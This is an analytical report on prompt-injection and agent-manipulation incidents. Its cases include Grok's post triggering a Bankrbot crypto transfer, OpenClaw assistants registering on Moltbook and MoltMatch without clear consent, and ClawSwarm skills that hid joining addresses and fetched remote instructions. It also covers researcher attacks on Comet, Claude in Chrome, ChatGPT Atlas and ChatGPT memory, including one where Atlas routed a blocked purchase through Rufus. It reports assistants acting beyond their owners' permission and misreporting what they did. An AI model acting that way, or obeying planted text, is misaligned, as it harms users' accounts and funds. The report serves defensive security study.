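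*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a form of Hardy's confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks another that has it, and the second accepts the request as legitimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a hidden request for a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only given it permission to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can verify who is calling but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

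Bankrbot was in a better position than that payment service because Grok's post was a reply in a public thread, where the request that prompted it could be read for at least a few minutes. Bankr's developers could have made the bot check who had started the exchange. They could also have kept the simpler rule from 2025, under which the bot ignored Grok altogether and didn't have to judge what any post meant. Researchers have built a comparable chain from a hijacked AI browser and Amazon's shopping assistant.

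Grok's operator, xAI, arguably shares the blame. CryptoSlate suggests that a chatbot's operator could screen its replies for text that looks like a command to another tool, which would have helped here. But xAI can't know every service that reads Grok's posts, because any developer can start one without telling the company. The operator of the bot that spends the money does know which messages the bot obeys, and can also check the recipient and amount against preset limits. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that this check works however the agent was persuaded.

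The same work describes a loss that, unlike the Grok theft, involved no trick. An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports attribute the transfer to error. In both cases, the software let an agent give away a large sum in response to a message.

### What Bankr and xAI answered

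In its first answer, Bankr's team wrote of the wallet that "Bankr doesn’t custody it or hold keys" and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". Vadim, an AI agent specialist quoted by Cryptoast, disagreed, saying that Bankr had operational control and simply executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed. Both statements can be true if they use "control" in different senses. Bankr may never have held the keys, but Privy's case study describes users delegating their wallets' activity to Bankrbot, and Bankr's software determined which posts counted as orders.

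Bankr also admitted that it had lost the old rule against Grok's replies, and said it had added a stronger block. It pointed wallet owners to several optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, whereas CryptoSlate says they were already available. Either way, they would have done little to protect Grok's wallet, because according to Deployer it had no administrator at xAI who could have turned them on.

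Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated help page, lists a limit of $500 per transaction and $500 per day that applies unless the owner changes it. At that rate, removing $150,000 would take 300 days. The page does not say when Bankr introduced the limit or whether club membership raises it. The list of permitted recipients would also have stopped the transfer, but it is off by default.

xAI does not appear to have made any public statement. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that Grok "confirmed the incident on X" and described it as a prompt injection attack on its Bankr wallet. That is a chatbot's output and not a company's position, and Grok could have taken the explanation from other people's posts. xAI's silence also leaves open who owned the money. Bankr had created the wallet automatically, and it was the DRB community,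 not xAI, that pursued the attacker and negotiated over the remaining 20%.

### The breach of 14 wallets

In May 2026, Bankr suffered another loss that is easily confused with the Grok theft. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that an attacker got into 14 wallets, and that Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the victims in full. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) puts the losses at $150,000. Neither article supports a higher figure of about $440,000 that has also been linked to Bankr.

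The cause of the breach is uncertain. The security auditor QuillAudits (2026) lists a Bankr loss of $170,000 among thefts in which attackers had obtained secret keys. If that entry refers to the 14 wallets, the breach was an ordinary key theft, and the attackers didn't need to deceive an assistant. But $170,000 is also AMBCrypto's rounded figure for the Grok theft, in which nobody stole a key, so QuillAudits may have meant that theft and misclassified it. Without better evidence, the 14 wallets should not count as a case of manipulating an AI assistant.

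## Assistants that registered on websites their owners had not chosen

Meta's support assistant and Bankrbot acted on existing accounts, but in early 2026 other assistants opened new ones, some on websites their owners had not chosen. Registering can publish a profile in the owner's name, leave a secret key on the owner's computer, and give the website a way to keep sending the assistant instructions. Consent is harder to judge here than in the earlier cases, because an owner may have asked for something close to what the assistant did.

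The cases all involve OpenClaw, a free assistant that people download and connect to a language model. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created it in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which explains the names of several websites built for it. Users talk to OpenClaw through WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can send emails and buy things online. It learns new tasks from skill files, and users share thousands of these on ClawHub, a public registry.

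### How Moltbook enrolled assistants

Moltbook is a social network on which OpenClaw assistants post and comment, much as people do on Reddit. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how they joined. Following instructions on the home page, an owner sent their assistant a one-line message with the address of a skill file and a request to follow it. The assistant read the file, saved copies of Moltbook's instructions on the owner's computer and registered an account. It then sent the owner a link to claim the account, and the owner posted on X to prove ownership. When Willison wrote, on 30 January 2026, the home page showed a count of 32,912 assistants.

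Moltbook's instructions were not hidden, unlike the paragraph that started the registration in the invented boot-review example. Each assistant's owner agreed twice, first by sending the message and then by claiming the account. This was not prompt injection, because the owner had told the assistant to obey the file.

The weak point was a later instruction in the same file, which had the assistant add an entry to its list of periodic tasks. Whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the assistant was to fetch another file from Moltbook and follow the instructions in it. Because that file could change, an owner who read everything carefully on the first day had approved only that day's text. Willison remarked that users had to hope the site's owner never acted against them and nobody broke into the site.

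If owners will tell their assistants to follow a page of joining instructions, an attacker doesn't need to disguise a payload as part of a web page. He can publish a harmless file of instructions, wait until many assistants are checking in, and then change what they fetch, so inspecting the original file would not reveal the attack.

Security companies described related methods at about the same time. Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Fortune (2026), warned that an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments in an assistant's long-term memory, which the assistant would later assemble into instructions. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products, reported in February that attackers were already abusing skills in several ways. Some skills alter what an assistant will do the next time it starts (*From Automation to Infection (Part II)*, 2026).

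Attackers also used Moltbook's posts. According to *No Agent's Land*, an essay responding to a study by the research company 10a Labs, the company found hostile instructions embedded in ordinary discussion across the site, which a few participants were spreading to many assistants. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) traces malicious skills that fake AI personas promoted there to run crypto scams and steal private keys. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* identifies the campaign as Bob-ptp and describes it as still active. Even an assistant that joined Moltbook with its owner's consent therefore began reading text from people the owner knew nothing about.

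### The dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do and told it to join Moltbook "and other platforms", according to *Hot bots* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report published in The Star. He later found that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where assistants look for partners on their owners' behalf, and was screening potential dates. It had not found him a match. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

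Luo's instruction literally covered MoltMatch, which is a platform, but a person given the same errand would probably have asked before joining a dating site, where a profile describes someone's character and invites strangers to make contact. Luo had consented to registration in general without considering dating sites. His exact words would help show how far the assistant strayed, but "and other platforms" is AFP's paraphrase, and no other independent account has appeared.

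AFP does not explain how the assistant found MoltMatch, so it is unclear whether anyone manipulated it. The assistant may have searched for sites that accept assistants and picked one, in which case it made a poor guess about a vague instruction and no outsider was to blame. Or it may have read an invitation, perhaps on Moltbook, where interest in the idea was high. An invitation is ordinary advertising if the assistant weighs it against what its owner wants, but it meets the usual definition of prompt injection if the assistant treats it as an order, even if its author meant no harm.

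Manipulation also requires an author who is trying to get around the owner's decision, for example by hiding the text or lying about its purpose. There is no evidence of such an author in Luo's case. In its August 2026 report on 122 test runs, the UK AI Security Institute found that accounts can be misused without such an author.

A second complaint about MoltMatch is easily confused with Luo's. AFP found that "June Wu", the third most wanted profile on a version of the site run by the company Nectar AI, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI assistant, did not use dating apps and had not agreed to the use of her pictures. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an assistant to a fake X account bearing her photographs, which would make this impersonation by a human. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent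 Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), whose summary is machine-written, instead attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be hard to tell whether an assistant misbehaved because it was badly designed or because its user told it to. A stranger could also have told it to. The owner would see the same unexpected profile in each case, and could identify the cause only from a record of what the assistant had read beforehand. Asking the owner to confirm each new registration would be simpler, because it would stop registrations caused by either a bad guess or a hostile instruction.

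### What the ClawSwarm skills did

In April 2026 the security company Manifold reported a campaign that came closer to manipulation. An account named imaflytok had published 30 skills on ClawHub that recruited OpenClaw assistants into a network called ClawSwarm. ThreatCluster's *ClawSwarm Campaign Co-opts AI Agents for Crypto Mining*, a summary of Manifold's findings, reports about 9,800 combined downloads of the skills. According to the summary, the assistants registered with an outside server, reported their capabilities and generated crypto wallets without their users' consent. It compares the campaign to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator.

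The main skill, described in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm*, openly offered to enrol an assistant in a network where it could earn cryptocurrency and build a reputation. Its registration script took a name for the assistant from a file in the owner's workspace, or from details of the computer, and sent it to the server with a description and a list of capabilities. The server sent back an identity number and a secret, which the script saved on disk.

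In an arrangement much like Moltbook's, the skill then directed the assistant to fetch a "heartbeat" file from the server every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. The file was personalised, so whoever ran the server could send one assistant different instructions from the rest. An owner who wanted the assistant to earn money might have agreed to the registration, but could not have known what instructions the server would send a week later.

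Another skill dealt with visibility. The review in ClawHub's *OADP Beacon* (2026) found that the skill's script sent the name of the owner's computer to the server and added markers to two of the assistant's workspace files, including its list of periodic tasks. The markers contained the network's addresses, so an assistant that later read those files would see them again. The reviewer thought the skill's claims of permanence were exaggerated, because the script did not change how the assistant started up.

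The example code in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Agent Wallet* skill created a wallet's private key, displayed it on the screen and saved it unencrypted in a local file. Anyone who obtained the file could spend whatever the wallet held. ClawHub's audit of the skill describes careless handling of the key, but does not describe the key being sent to the ClawSwarm server, which would have let the server's operator empty the wallet. The audit does advise users to check the service before sending it information about a wallet.

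The clearest case of concealment is *Cron Helper*, a ClawHub skill for scheduling tasks. Its scheduling instructions were straightforward, but its author had put the addresses for joining ClawSwarm in a comment, which an assistant would see in the raw file but a person would miss on the formatted page. The audit warns that the addresses might induce users or their software to contact the network, but it does not describe any automatic registration. Owners who installed Cron Helper to schedule a backup had not agreed to join ClawSwarm, though their assistants may not have joined it.

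One skill tried to recruit members of Moltbook to another network, ClawSwarm. *Moltbook Refugee*, a copy of the skill on Implexa's website, claims that Moltbook had shut down and that 770,000 assistants had lost their identities overnight. It gave assistants a single command for moving to ClawSwarm, where they could introduce themselves as new arrivals. Whether or not Moltbook was offline at the time, the pitch was aimed at assistants that had already joined one network by reading a file and might do so again.

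### Why antivirus scanners passed them

The antivirus company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Findings like this led ClawHub, which publishes skills that people upload, to have VirusTotal screen them.

On VirusTotal, all 65 antivirus vendors that checked the main ClawSwarm skill found nothing wrong with it. All 63 that checked Cron Helper and all 64 that checked the wallet skill also passed them. Antivirus products look mainly for malicious code, such as a program that steals passwords or opens a back door. The ClawSwarm script sent an ordinary web request and saved the reply, as many harmless programs do. The most important part of the skill was an English sentence asking the assistant to keep obeying a remote file. As Unit 42 explains, such instructions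 need no conventional exploit, because the assistant carries them out with the access it already has. A scanner can also check only what the publisher has uploaded, and the heartbeat file stayed on the publisher's server.

Some checks did flag the skills. ClawHub also has a language model compare a skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and code do. This review labelled OADP Beacon suspicious on 1 March, weeks before Manifold published its findings. A separate audit of the main skill, displayed in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* beside the 65 clean verdicts, described the heartbeat as a command-and-control pattern, the way a botnet's operator directs infected machines. In mid-April, the main skill's page showed a "Suspicious" label from both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scan.

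These reviews were less consistent than the antivirus results. VirusTotal rated ClawHub's *Agent Treasury*, a wallet skill by the same publisher, "Benign", while ClawHub's scan rated it "Suspicious". On 1 May, after Manifold's report, the review in ClawHub's *Hedera Data API* (2026) passed another of the publisher's skills on the grounds that its registration step was optional. That reasoning is defensible if the owner decides whether to register, but weaker if the assistant can decide by itself. ClawHub's operators have said that they get better results by combining several scanners with a model that weighs the findings than by relying on any one scanner.

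A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. ClawHub flagged the main skill but still offered it for download. It advised owners to leave the heartbeat off until they had inspected what the server sent, and to require their approval before the assistant posted, used credentials or did anything involving money. This is sensible advice for a person reading the page, but an assistant that installs a skill by itself may never show the warning to its owner.

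### How many assistants joined

The 9,800 downloads are a poor measure of how many assistants were registered. One owner may have downloaded several of the 30 skills, and researchers, scanners and sites that copy the registry also download them. Someone who installed a skill may never have used the part that registered the assistant.

ClawHub's counts suggest that few people got that far. Its pages for three listings show 937 downloads in total and one recorded install. The main skill had 450 downloads and no installs, Agent Treasury had 309 and none, and the *Agent Economy Starter Kit*, which told owners how to register an assistant for paid work, had 178 and one. Those pages do not explain how ClawHub counts an install, and the figures might not include an assistant that only read the file.

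The publisher's claims also suggest that ClawSwarm had few members relative to its downloads. Moltbook Refugee advertised 32 members, and ClawHub's *Agent Ping* advertised more than 35. The starter kit's page listed 54 by 20 March, and the main skill's page listed "66+" by mid-April. A publisher trying to attract members has reason to exaggerate, and some of the members may have been the publisher's own test accounts. If the claims are roughly right, ClawSwarm had about one member for every 150 downloads. The claims do not show how many members joined without their owners' knowledge.

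### "Mining" and the publisher's side

The campaign's published skills offered payment for completed tasks, such as writing code or doing research, in HBAR and SOL, the currencies of the Hedera and Solana networks. Agent Ping listed seven funded tasks with a total reward of 395 HBAR. ThreatCluster says the campaign's purpose was crypto mining, which normally means using a computer's processing power to earn newly issued coins. The heartbeat could in principle have delivered instructions to mine, but there is no evidence that it did. "Recruitment for paid tasks" would be a more accurate label, although it is unclear how much anyone was paid. ClawHub's review of the starter kit found no explanation of how payouts worked or who controlled the funds.

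The publisher does not appear to have answered Manifold in public, but it did set out a policy on consent in another skill, ClawHub's *OADP Agent Discovery*. Under that policy, an assistant may look for signs of other networks on web pages without sending any data, but it may contact or join a network only after its owner has named that network as trusted. The publisher promises that "the skill never auto-trusts". By default, even an approved greeting reveals nothing about the assistant.

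This policy is reasonable, and it answers the charge of covert recruitment for that one skill. The publisher's other skills did not follow it. OADP Beacon sent the name of the owner's computer to the server, and the main skill advertised automatic registration. Cron Helper put the joining addresses where an owner was unlikely to see them. The discovery skill also gave ClawSwarm as its only example of a network to join.

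ClawSwarm may have been a clumsy attempt to build a marketplace quickly, or preparation for something worse. Unlike with Bob-ptp, the published evidence shows no theft or harmful heartbeat instruction. Concealing the addresses in Cron Helper is hard to excuse under either explanation.

### Earlier cases

No well-documented case from 2023 to 2025 shows an outsider getting a chatbot to register on a website. Greshake and colleagues tested tool calls only on mock applications, and the researchers who got the AI browser Comet to log in with an emailed code were using an existing account. The nearest precedent is Grok's crypto wallet, which xAI does not seem to have asked for. The wallet was a by-product of strangers prompting Grok because they wanted a new token.

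Part of the reason may be that, before OpenClaw spread, few people had assistants that could complete a registration unaided. Unwanted registrations are also easy to miss, because a free account costs its owner nothing at first and the owner may never hear from the site.

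## Researchers' demonstrations on AI browsers and mail-connected assistants

Most of the public evidence about hijacked AI browsers comes from security researchers who attacked accounts they had set up or controlled. These attacks reach accounts the user already has, such as a mailbox, a password manager or a shop with a saved card, whereas the OpenClaw assistants opened new ones. The researchers report no victims outside their own tests. Their write-ups generally give dates but not version numbers.

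### A Reddit comment and a login code

The best-known test dates from the summer of 2025. The browser maker Brave was preparing to let its assistant, Leo, browse and buy things for users, and it examined how other products handled the risks, including Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes what happened when Comet summarised a page containing a hostile comment.

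The malicious instructions were in a comment on a Reddit post, behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user only opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet passed part of the page to its language model without distinguishing the user's request from the page's text, and the model followed the instructions in the comment.

The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then started a new login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and code on Reddit as a reply to the original comment. Together, they were enough to log in to the user's Perplexity account.

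The attack required the user to be logged in to Perplexity and Gmail, as Comet users often are. The attacker would also have had to act quickly, because one-time codes usually expire within minutes and anyone else reading the thread could have used this one. Later demonstrations kept stolen data from other readers by sending it to a private server.

A Perplexity account may not be worth much to a thief. The test matters mainly because many other services also email a code to anyone who asks to log in or reset a password, since they assume only the owner can read the mailbox.

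### Why the rules that keep sites apart did not help

People often have their bank, their mailbox and a stranger's web page open at the same time. This is reasonably safe because of the same-origin policy, which browsers have applied since 1995. An origin is roughly one website (more exactly, one combination of protocol, host name and port). The policy stops one origin's code from reading what another origin has sent to the browser, so a hostile page can't read the Gmail tab beside it. A related mechanism, cross-origin resource sharing, lets a site specify other sites that may read its data.

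The Reddit comment contained no executable code and never connected to Gmail. The assistant opened Gmail itself. The same-origin policy doesn't stop users from reading a login code in one tab and typing it into another, and it didn't stop Comet's assistant, which worked with the user's full privileges. Each step was also something people do every day, such as looking at an account page, requesting a login code, opening an email or replying to a comment, and the policy doesn't prevent these steps from being combined in a harmful order.

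*Grand Theft Atlas*, from Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, compares the problem to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Websites defend against it by including in their forms a secret token that outside pages cannot read or supply. An AI browser gets past this defence because it loads the real form, token included, and submits it as the user would.

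A team at the University of Washington examined the same weakness in seven AI browsers and presented the results in April 2026. Four of the seven gave attackers possible ways around the same-origin policy. The team carried out a working attack only on ChatGPT Atlas, in which one website took information from another when one was embedded in the other, as if an advertisement on a webmail page could copy the mail. The team found the right conditions for a similar attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Browsers that gave their assistants fewer permissions were generally safer, and Firefox AI Mode, which could do the least, was the least risky.

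The same researchers found that some assistants mixed information from different sites when they compressed their memory. An assistant might reject a web page's instruction to post the user's bank number, yet store the instruction and later read it with no record of its source. The researchers present this as a risk and do not claim to have stolen anything that way.

### Perplexity's repairs and Brave's proposals

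Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Two days later Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then tested again and wrote in a note added to the post that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem a second time. The note does not describe what still worked, so it is hard to tell whether the original comment would have succeeded or only a variation on it.

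Chaikin and Sahib suggest four defences. The browser should keep the user's request separate from the page's contents, check each proposed action against that request, and ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. It should also keep its more powerful mode apart from ordinary browsing, so that a user who only wants a summary doesn't give the assistant access to every site they are logged in to.

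Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on Brave's post of the same title, doubted that the first of these would work because, like David C, he knew of no convincing way to make a model keep the user's request separate from the page's content. He expected that the whole idea of an AI browser extension "cannot be built safely", and pointed out that Brave's Leo would face the same difficulty as Comet.

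The fourth defence avoids his objection because it doesn't depend on the model. If the assistant can read only the page in front of it, no comment can make it fetch a code from Gmail. Users who want a summary would lose almost nothing, but this defence would not help with tasks that also need other accounts.

### Accounts that open other accounts

A password manager is a better target than a mailbox. In September 2025, 1Password, which stores a user's passwords in an encrypted vault, announced a partnership with Perplexity that brought its extension to Perplexity's Comet browser. On 3 November, Zenity reported to both companies that a calendar invitation could cause Comet to access the vault, as detailed in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*.

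The invitation showed normal meeting details at the top, with the payload far below them. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, Comet went to 1Password's website, where the extension logged it in automatically. Comet then opened a stored entry, revealed the password, and sent the username and password to the researchers by loading a web address that contained them. It told the user that it had finished with the meeting.

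In a second version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself. It also copied the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires along with the password for logins from a new device. An attacker with both could have taken the entire vault and locked the owner out.

Both versions required the user to have the extension installed and unlocked. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. Two-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from logging in with the new password and the Secret Key, but it would not have protected individual entries, because Comet read those inside an open session.

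Zenity and much of the press coverage call this a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the user does not have to click on anything malicious. But the user did have to ask Comet to handle an invitation from an outsider, so someone who deals with invitations by hand would not have been exposed.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how a single email gave researchers access to several of a user's accounts through Claude's Chrome extension. The user asked Claude to summarise recent messages, one of which contained hidden instructions. Claude then ran the researchers' code inside the user's logged-in sessions. The code copied the Gmail inbox and gave an outside account access to every file in Google Drive, access that would have remained after a password change. It also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts by requesting login or reset messages and collecting them from the inbox,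 a method Brave had earlier shown on one service.

Claude's model played a smaller part in this attack than Comet's did in Brave's test. It refused code that looked suspicious, so the researchers got it to load a program whose contents it had not seen. Conventional software carried out most of the remaining steps. For the Slack takeover, a second copy of Claude, controlled by the researchers, filled in the login page. A more cautious model would have had one good opportunity to stop the attack, before loading the program, and few afterwards.

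The extension has a mode in which Claude asks the user to approve a plan before it acts. Zenity Labs reports that the attack worked in this mode too, partly because Claude could run code on a page without separate approval for the site. The hidden text made Claude include access to Google Drive in the plan, and the user approved it. A careful user might have wondered why summarizing emails required Drive. The researchers thought most people would find the plan reasonable. That is plausible, but they did not test it on anyone who was unaware of the attack.

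### Messages and an order through ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity considered ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser for Mac, the best defended of the AI browsers it had tested. It reported two attacks on Atlas to OpenAI on 11 January 2026 and published them that August. Both began with a comment planted under a popular post on X. A user reading the thread asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment led Atlas to the researchers' website, which presented the harmful steps as part of the sign-up.

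In the first attack, Atlas opened WhatsApp in the browser and sent a phishing message to every contact. OpenAI had instructed Atlas to ask for confirmation before sending messages, but the planted text claimed the user had already agreed. Zenity Labs does not say who the contacts were, though they were presumably test accounts or colleagues.

In the second attack, on Amazon, Atlas put goods in the shopping cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's without resistance, but it would not press the final purchase button. After a couple of days of failed attempts, the researchers concluded that OpenAI had blocked the button in code. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order, which was for a tablet, but wrongly told the customer to expect an Xbox.

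Like Bankrbot, Rufus carried out another assistant's request because it came from the right account. Rufus had less chance of detecting the manipulation, because it had no access to the comment on X, whereas Grok's order to Bankrbot was part of a public thread.

Amazon did know that the delivery address had just changed. If its checkout had required fresh proof of identity for any order to a new address, the order would probably have failed, unless Atlas could get the proof from the user's mailbox. Such a check would also cover every way of placing an order. OpenAI's block covered only the button, and OpenAI could hardly have anticipated every assistant that a shop might put beside it.

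Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of the research, adds results for Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. In one set of attacks, the researchers put false entries in the browser's history, which the assistant later read as facts about the user. Planting the entries took one click, by either the user or the assistant. Atlas then gave an outsider access to a private code repository on GitHub, and Gemini deleted running servers in the user's Amazon cloud account.

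### What an email made ChatGPT do

An assistant can misuse a mailbox without an AI browser if the user has approved a connector. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks that the security company carried out on ChatGPT in September 2025. In the main one, the attacker emailed instructions to a user who had linked Gmail to ChatGPT. When the user asked for help with anything that involved reading the inbox, ChatGPT followed those instructions, looked for private information and sent it to an outside server before the user saw an answer.

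Another version lasted beyond one conversation. The user shared a file with ChatGPT, and text in the file added rules to ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between chats. ChatGPT then read the attacker's email and leaked data before answering each question. Radware also altered a medical history stored in the memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice.

In a third version, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and sent them out so that the same hostile email could go to each address. The attacker's server sent those emails, not ChatGPT, so this attack is less like a self-spreading worm than some descriptions suggest.

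These actions were serious, but none changed a password or gave anyone else control of an account. TechRadar's headline, *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, therefore overstates the result.

OpenAI had already built some limits into ChatGPT's software, including a rule that ChatGPT could not use a connector and then change its memory in the same chat. Radware found an order of events that the rule did not cover, much as Zenity found a way to make a purchase without the blocked button. Bugcrowd, which receives reports of security flaws for OpenAI, reproduced Radware's attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, nearly 12 weeks after the first report. TechRadar notes that Radware gave no details of the fix.

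### Fixed, optional or not a flaw

In a test published in June 2026, the security company LayerX used a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and then led the assistant to the user's GitHub account. The account held a harmless text file that stood in for login credentials. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that six AI browsers and extensions copied the file and sent it to the attacker. The six were Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Their vendors responded very differently, even though the attack was the same.

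According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not reply. Android Authority dates the reports to between October 2025 and January 2026, so the June headlines described the products as they had been at least five months earlier, and in Atlas's case shortly after its launch.

Perplexity was more responsive to Zenity. In February 2026 it improved its detection of planted instructions and required confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action. It also added a setting that bars the assistant from sites the user names. 1Password concluded that its own product had no vulnerability, but it added settings to turn off automatic login and to ask before filling in a password. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* describes the flaws as patched,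 which is fair for the invitation that Zenity used. But the strongest protections for a 1Password user are optional. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* points out that users have to switch on the 1Password settings and Comet's list of barred sites themselves.

Zenity had also been able to steal files from the user's computer. Perplexity blocked the assistant's access to them in code, which is Comet's only strong protection that is on by default. Zenity says its researchers got past the block twice by writing the file's address in forms that the block did not recognise.

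OpenAI replied to Zenity's report on Atlas on 17 February 2026, acknowledging "meaningful risks" from prompt injection and saying it was working on resistance to such attacks. It did not issue a patch for either attack, and Zenity Labs accepts that there was no single error to correct. OpenAI had already said publicly that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it planned to find attacks by automated testing and respond to them quickly (Fortune, 2025).

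Atlas is no longer available. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the target date for retiring it, a few days after Zenity published. OpenAI attributed the decision to people's reluctance to change browsers and did not mention security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* explains that the abilities Zenity exploited have moved to ChatGPT's desktop app and Chrome extension. Zenity's published attacks do not cover these successors, which may be better protected or have the same weakness.

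Anthropic closed Zenity's first report on the Chrome extension as "Informative", a category for reports that need no immediate fix. It said the second report, which described the account takeovers, was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs wrote in August that the risks persisted, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the findings on both Claude and Atlas remained unpatched. The article seems to rely on Zenity for this. Neither publication describes a new test of the complete attack on the August version of the extension.

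Part of the disagreement comes from the reporting programmes, which companies set up to receive software errors that an engineer can find and correct. An assistant that follows a stranger's text may have no such error in its code, so a vendor can reject the report under its own rules. But the rejection does not make the user's account any safer, and a user who hears that a company found "no vulnerability" could easily think the attack does not work.

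### How much a demonstration proves

The demonstrations leave little doubt that the attacks were possible. The researchers published videos or detailed accounts, and several companies confirmed the problem by fixing it, even though they had reason to deny it. Bugcrowd's reproduction of ZombieAgent is the best confirmation, because it came from people outside the company that found the flaw.

These demonstrations don't measure how often attacks succeed, because researchers can revise an attack until it works and then film the successful attempt. Radware told OpenAI that one variant had a "100% success rate", but its post does not give the number of attempts. Zenity Labs is more open about its failures and describes several versions of its website that Atlas refused to act on. Developers such as Anthropic publish success rates for fixed sets of attacks, but those rates don't measure whether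 one determined team can eventually get through.

The researchers also chose the victim's circumstances. To take over a 1Password account fully, they needed a user who ran Comet, had the extension unlocked, had no second factor and asked the assistant to handle the invitation. If each of the last three conditions held for half of Comet's users, independently of the others, the attack would work on one in eight of them. The true shares are unknown, but even a low share could produce many victims, because a single comment under a popular post can reach many people.

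Most of the researchers had something to sell. Brave says in its post that it was developing a competitor to Comet. Radware invites readers of its ZombieAgent account to test its protection for AI agents, and Zenity ends its overview by offering a product demonstration. LayerX sells security software for Atlas, Comet and Genspark, three of the browsers it tested. These interests affect which results reach the public, because such companies gain little by reporting failed attacks, but they don't make the published results false.

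The University of Washington study is a useful comparison because its researchers had no such product. Some of their funding came as gifts from Microsoft, which has its own AI browser but stood to gain little from a finding that the whole class of products is unsafe. They reached much the same conclusion as the companies but made more modest claims, reporting one working attack and three products that met the conditions for one. University of Washington researcher David Kohlbrenner nevertheless said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

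Demonstrations can also be misreported as real incidents. The OECD's incident monitor publishes machine-written summaries. Its entry on Zenity's August findings, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), describes them as "causing significant harm". Another entry, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that data theft had already occurred before OpenAI's fix. Radware's post describes no thefts except the company's own tests. A count of attacks based on these entries would include at least two with no known victims.

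No victims are known, but this is only weak evidence that criminals have not used these methods. In most of the demonstrations, the assistant also completed the task the user had asked for, so nothing seemed wrong. A person who found an unknown order on their Amazon account would probably suspect a stolen password, and Amazon would have recorded a purchase from the customer's own browser. The only record of the comment on X might be in the assistant's log, which would help only if the vendor had kept it and someone thought to check it.

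## Software flaws that let outsiders command an assistant

In the demonstrations on AI browsers, hostile text reached the model in a comment, an email or an invitation, and a more careful model might have ignored it. More care would not help against some software bugs, which make the software around the model present an outsider's text as the user's request. Nothing the model receives shows that a stranger wrote the text.

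Researchers disclosed bugs of this kind in products from Anthropic, ServiceNow and Microsoft in the first half of 2026. A shop's chatbot has a similar weakness if it accepts a forged chat history from a visitor.

### How any website could give Claude orders

On 26 December 2025 the security company Koi told Anthropic that any website could send instructions to Claude's Chrome extension as if the user had typed them. The user only had to open the page. Koi said the extension had over 3 million users. Koi's Oren Yomtov discovered the flaw, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in March under the codename ShadowPrompt.

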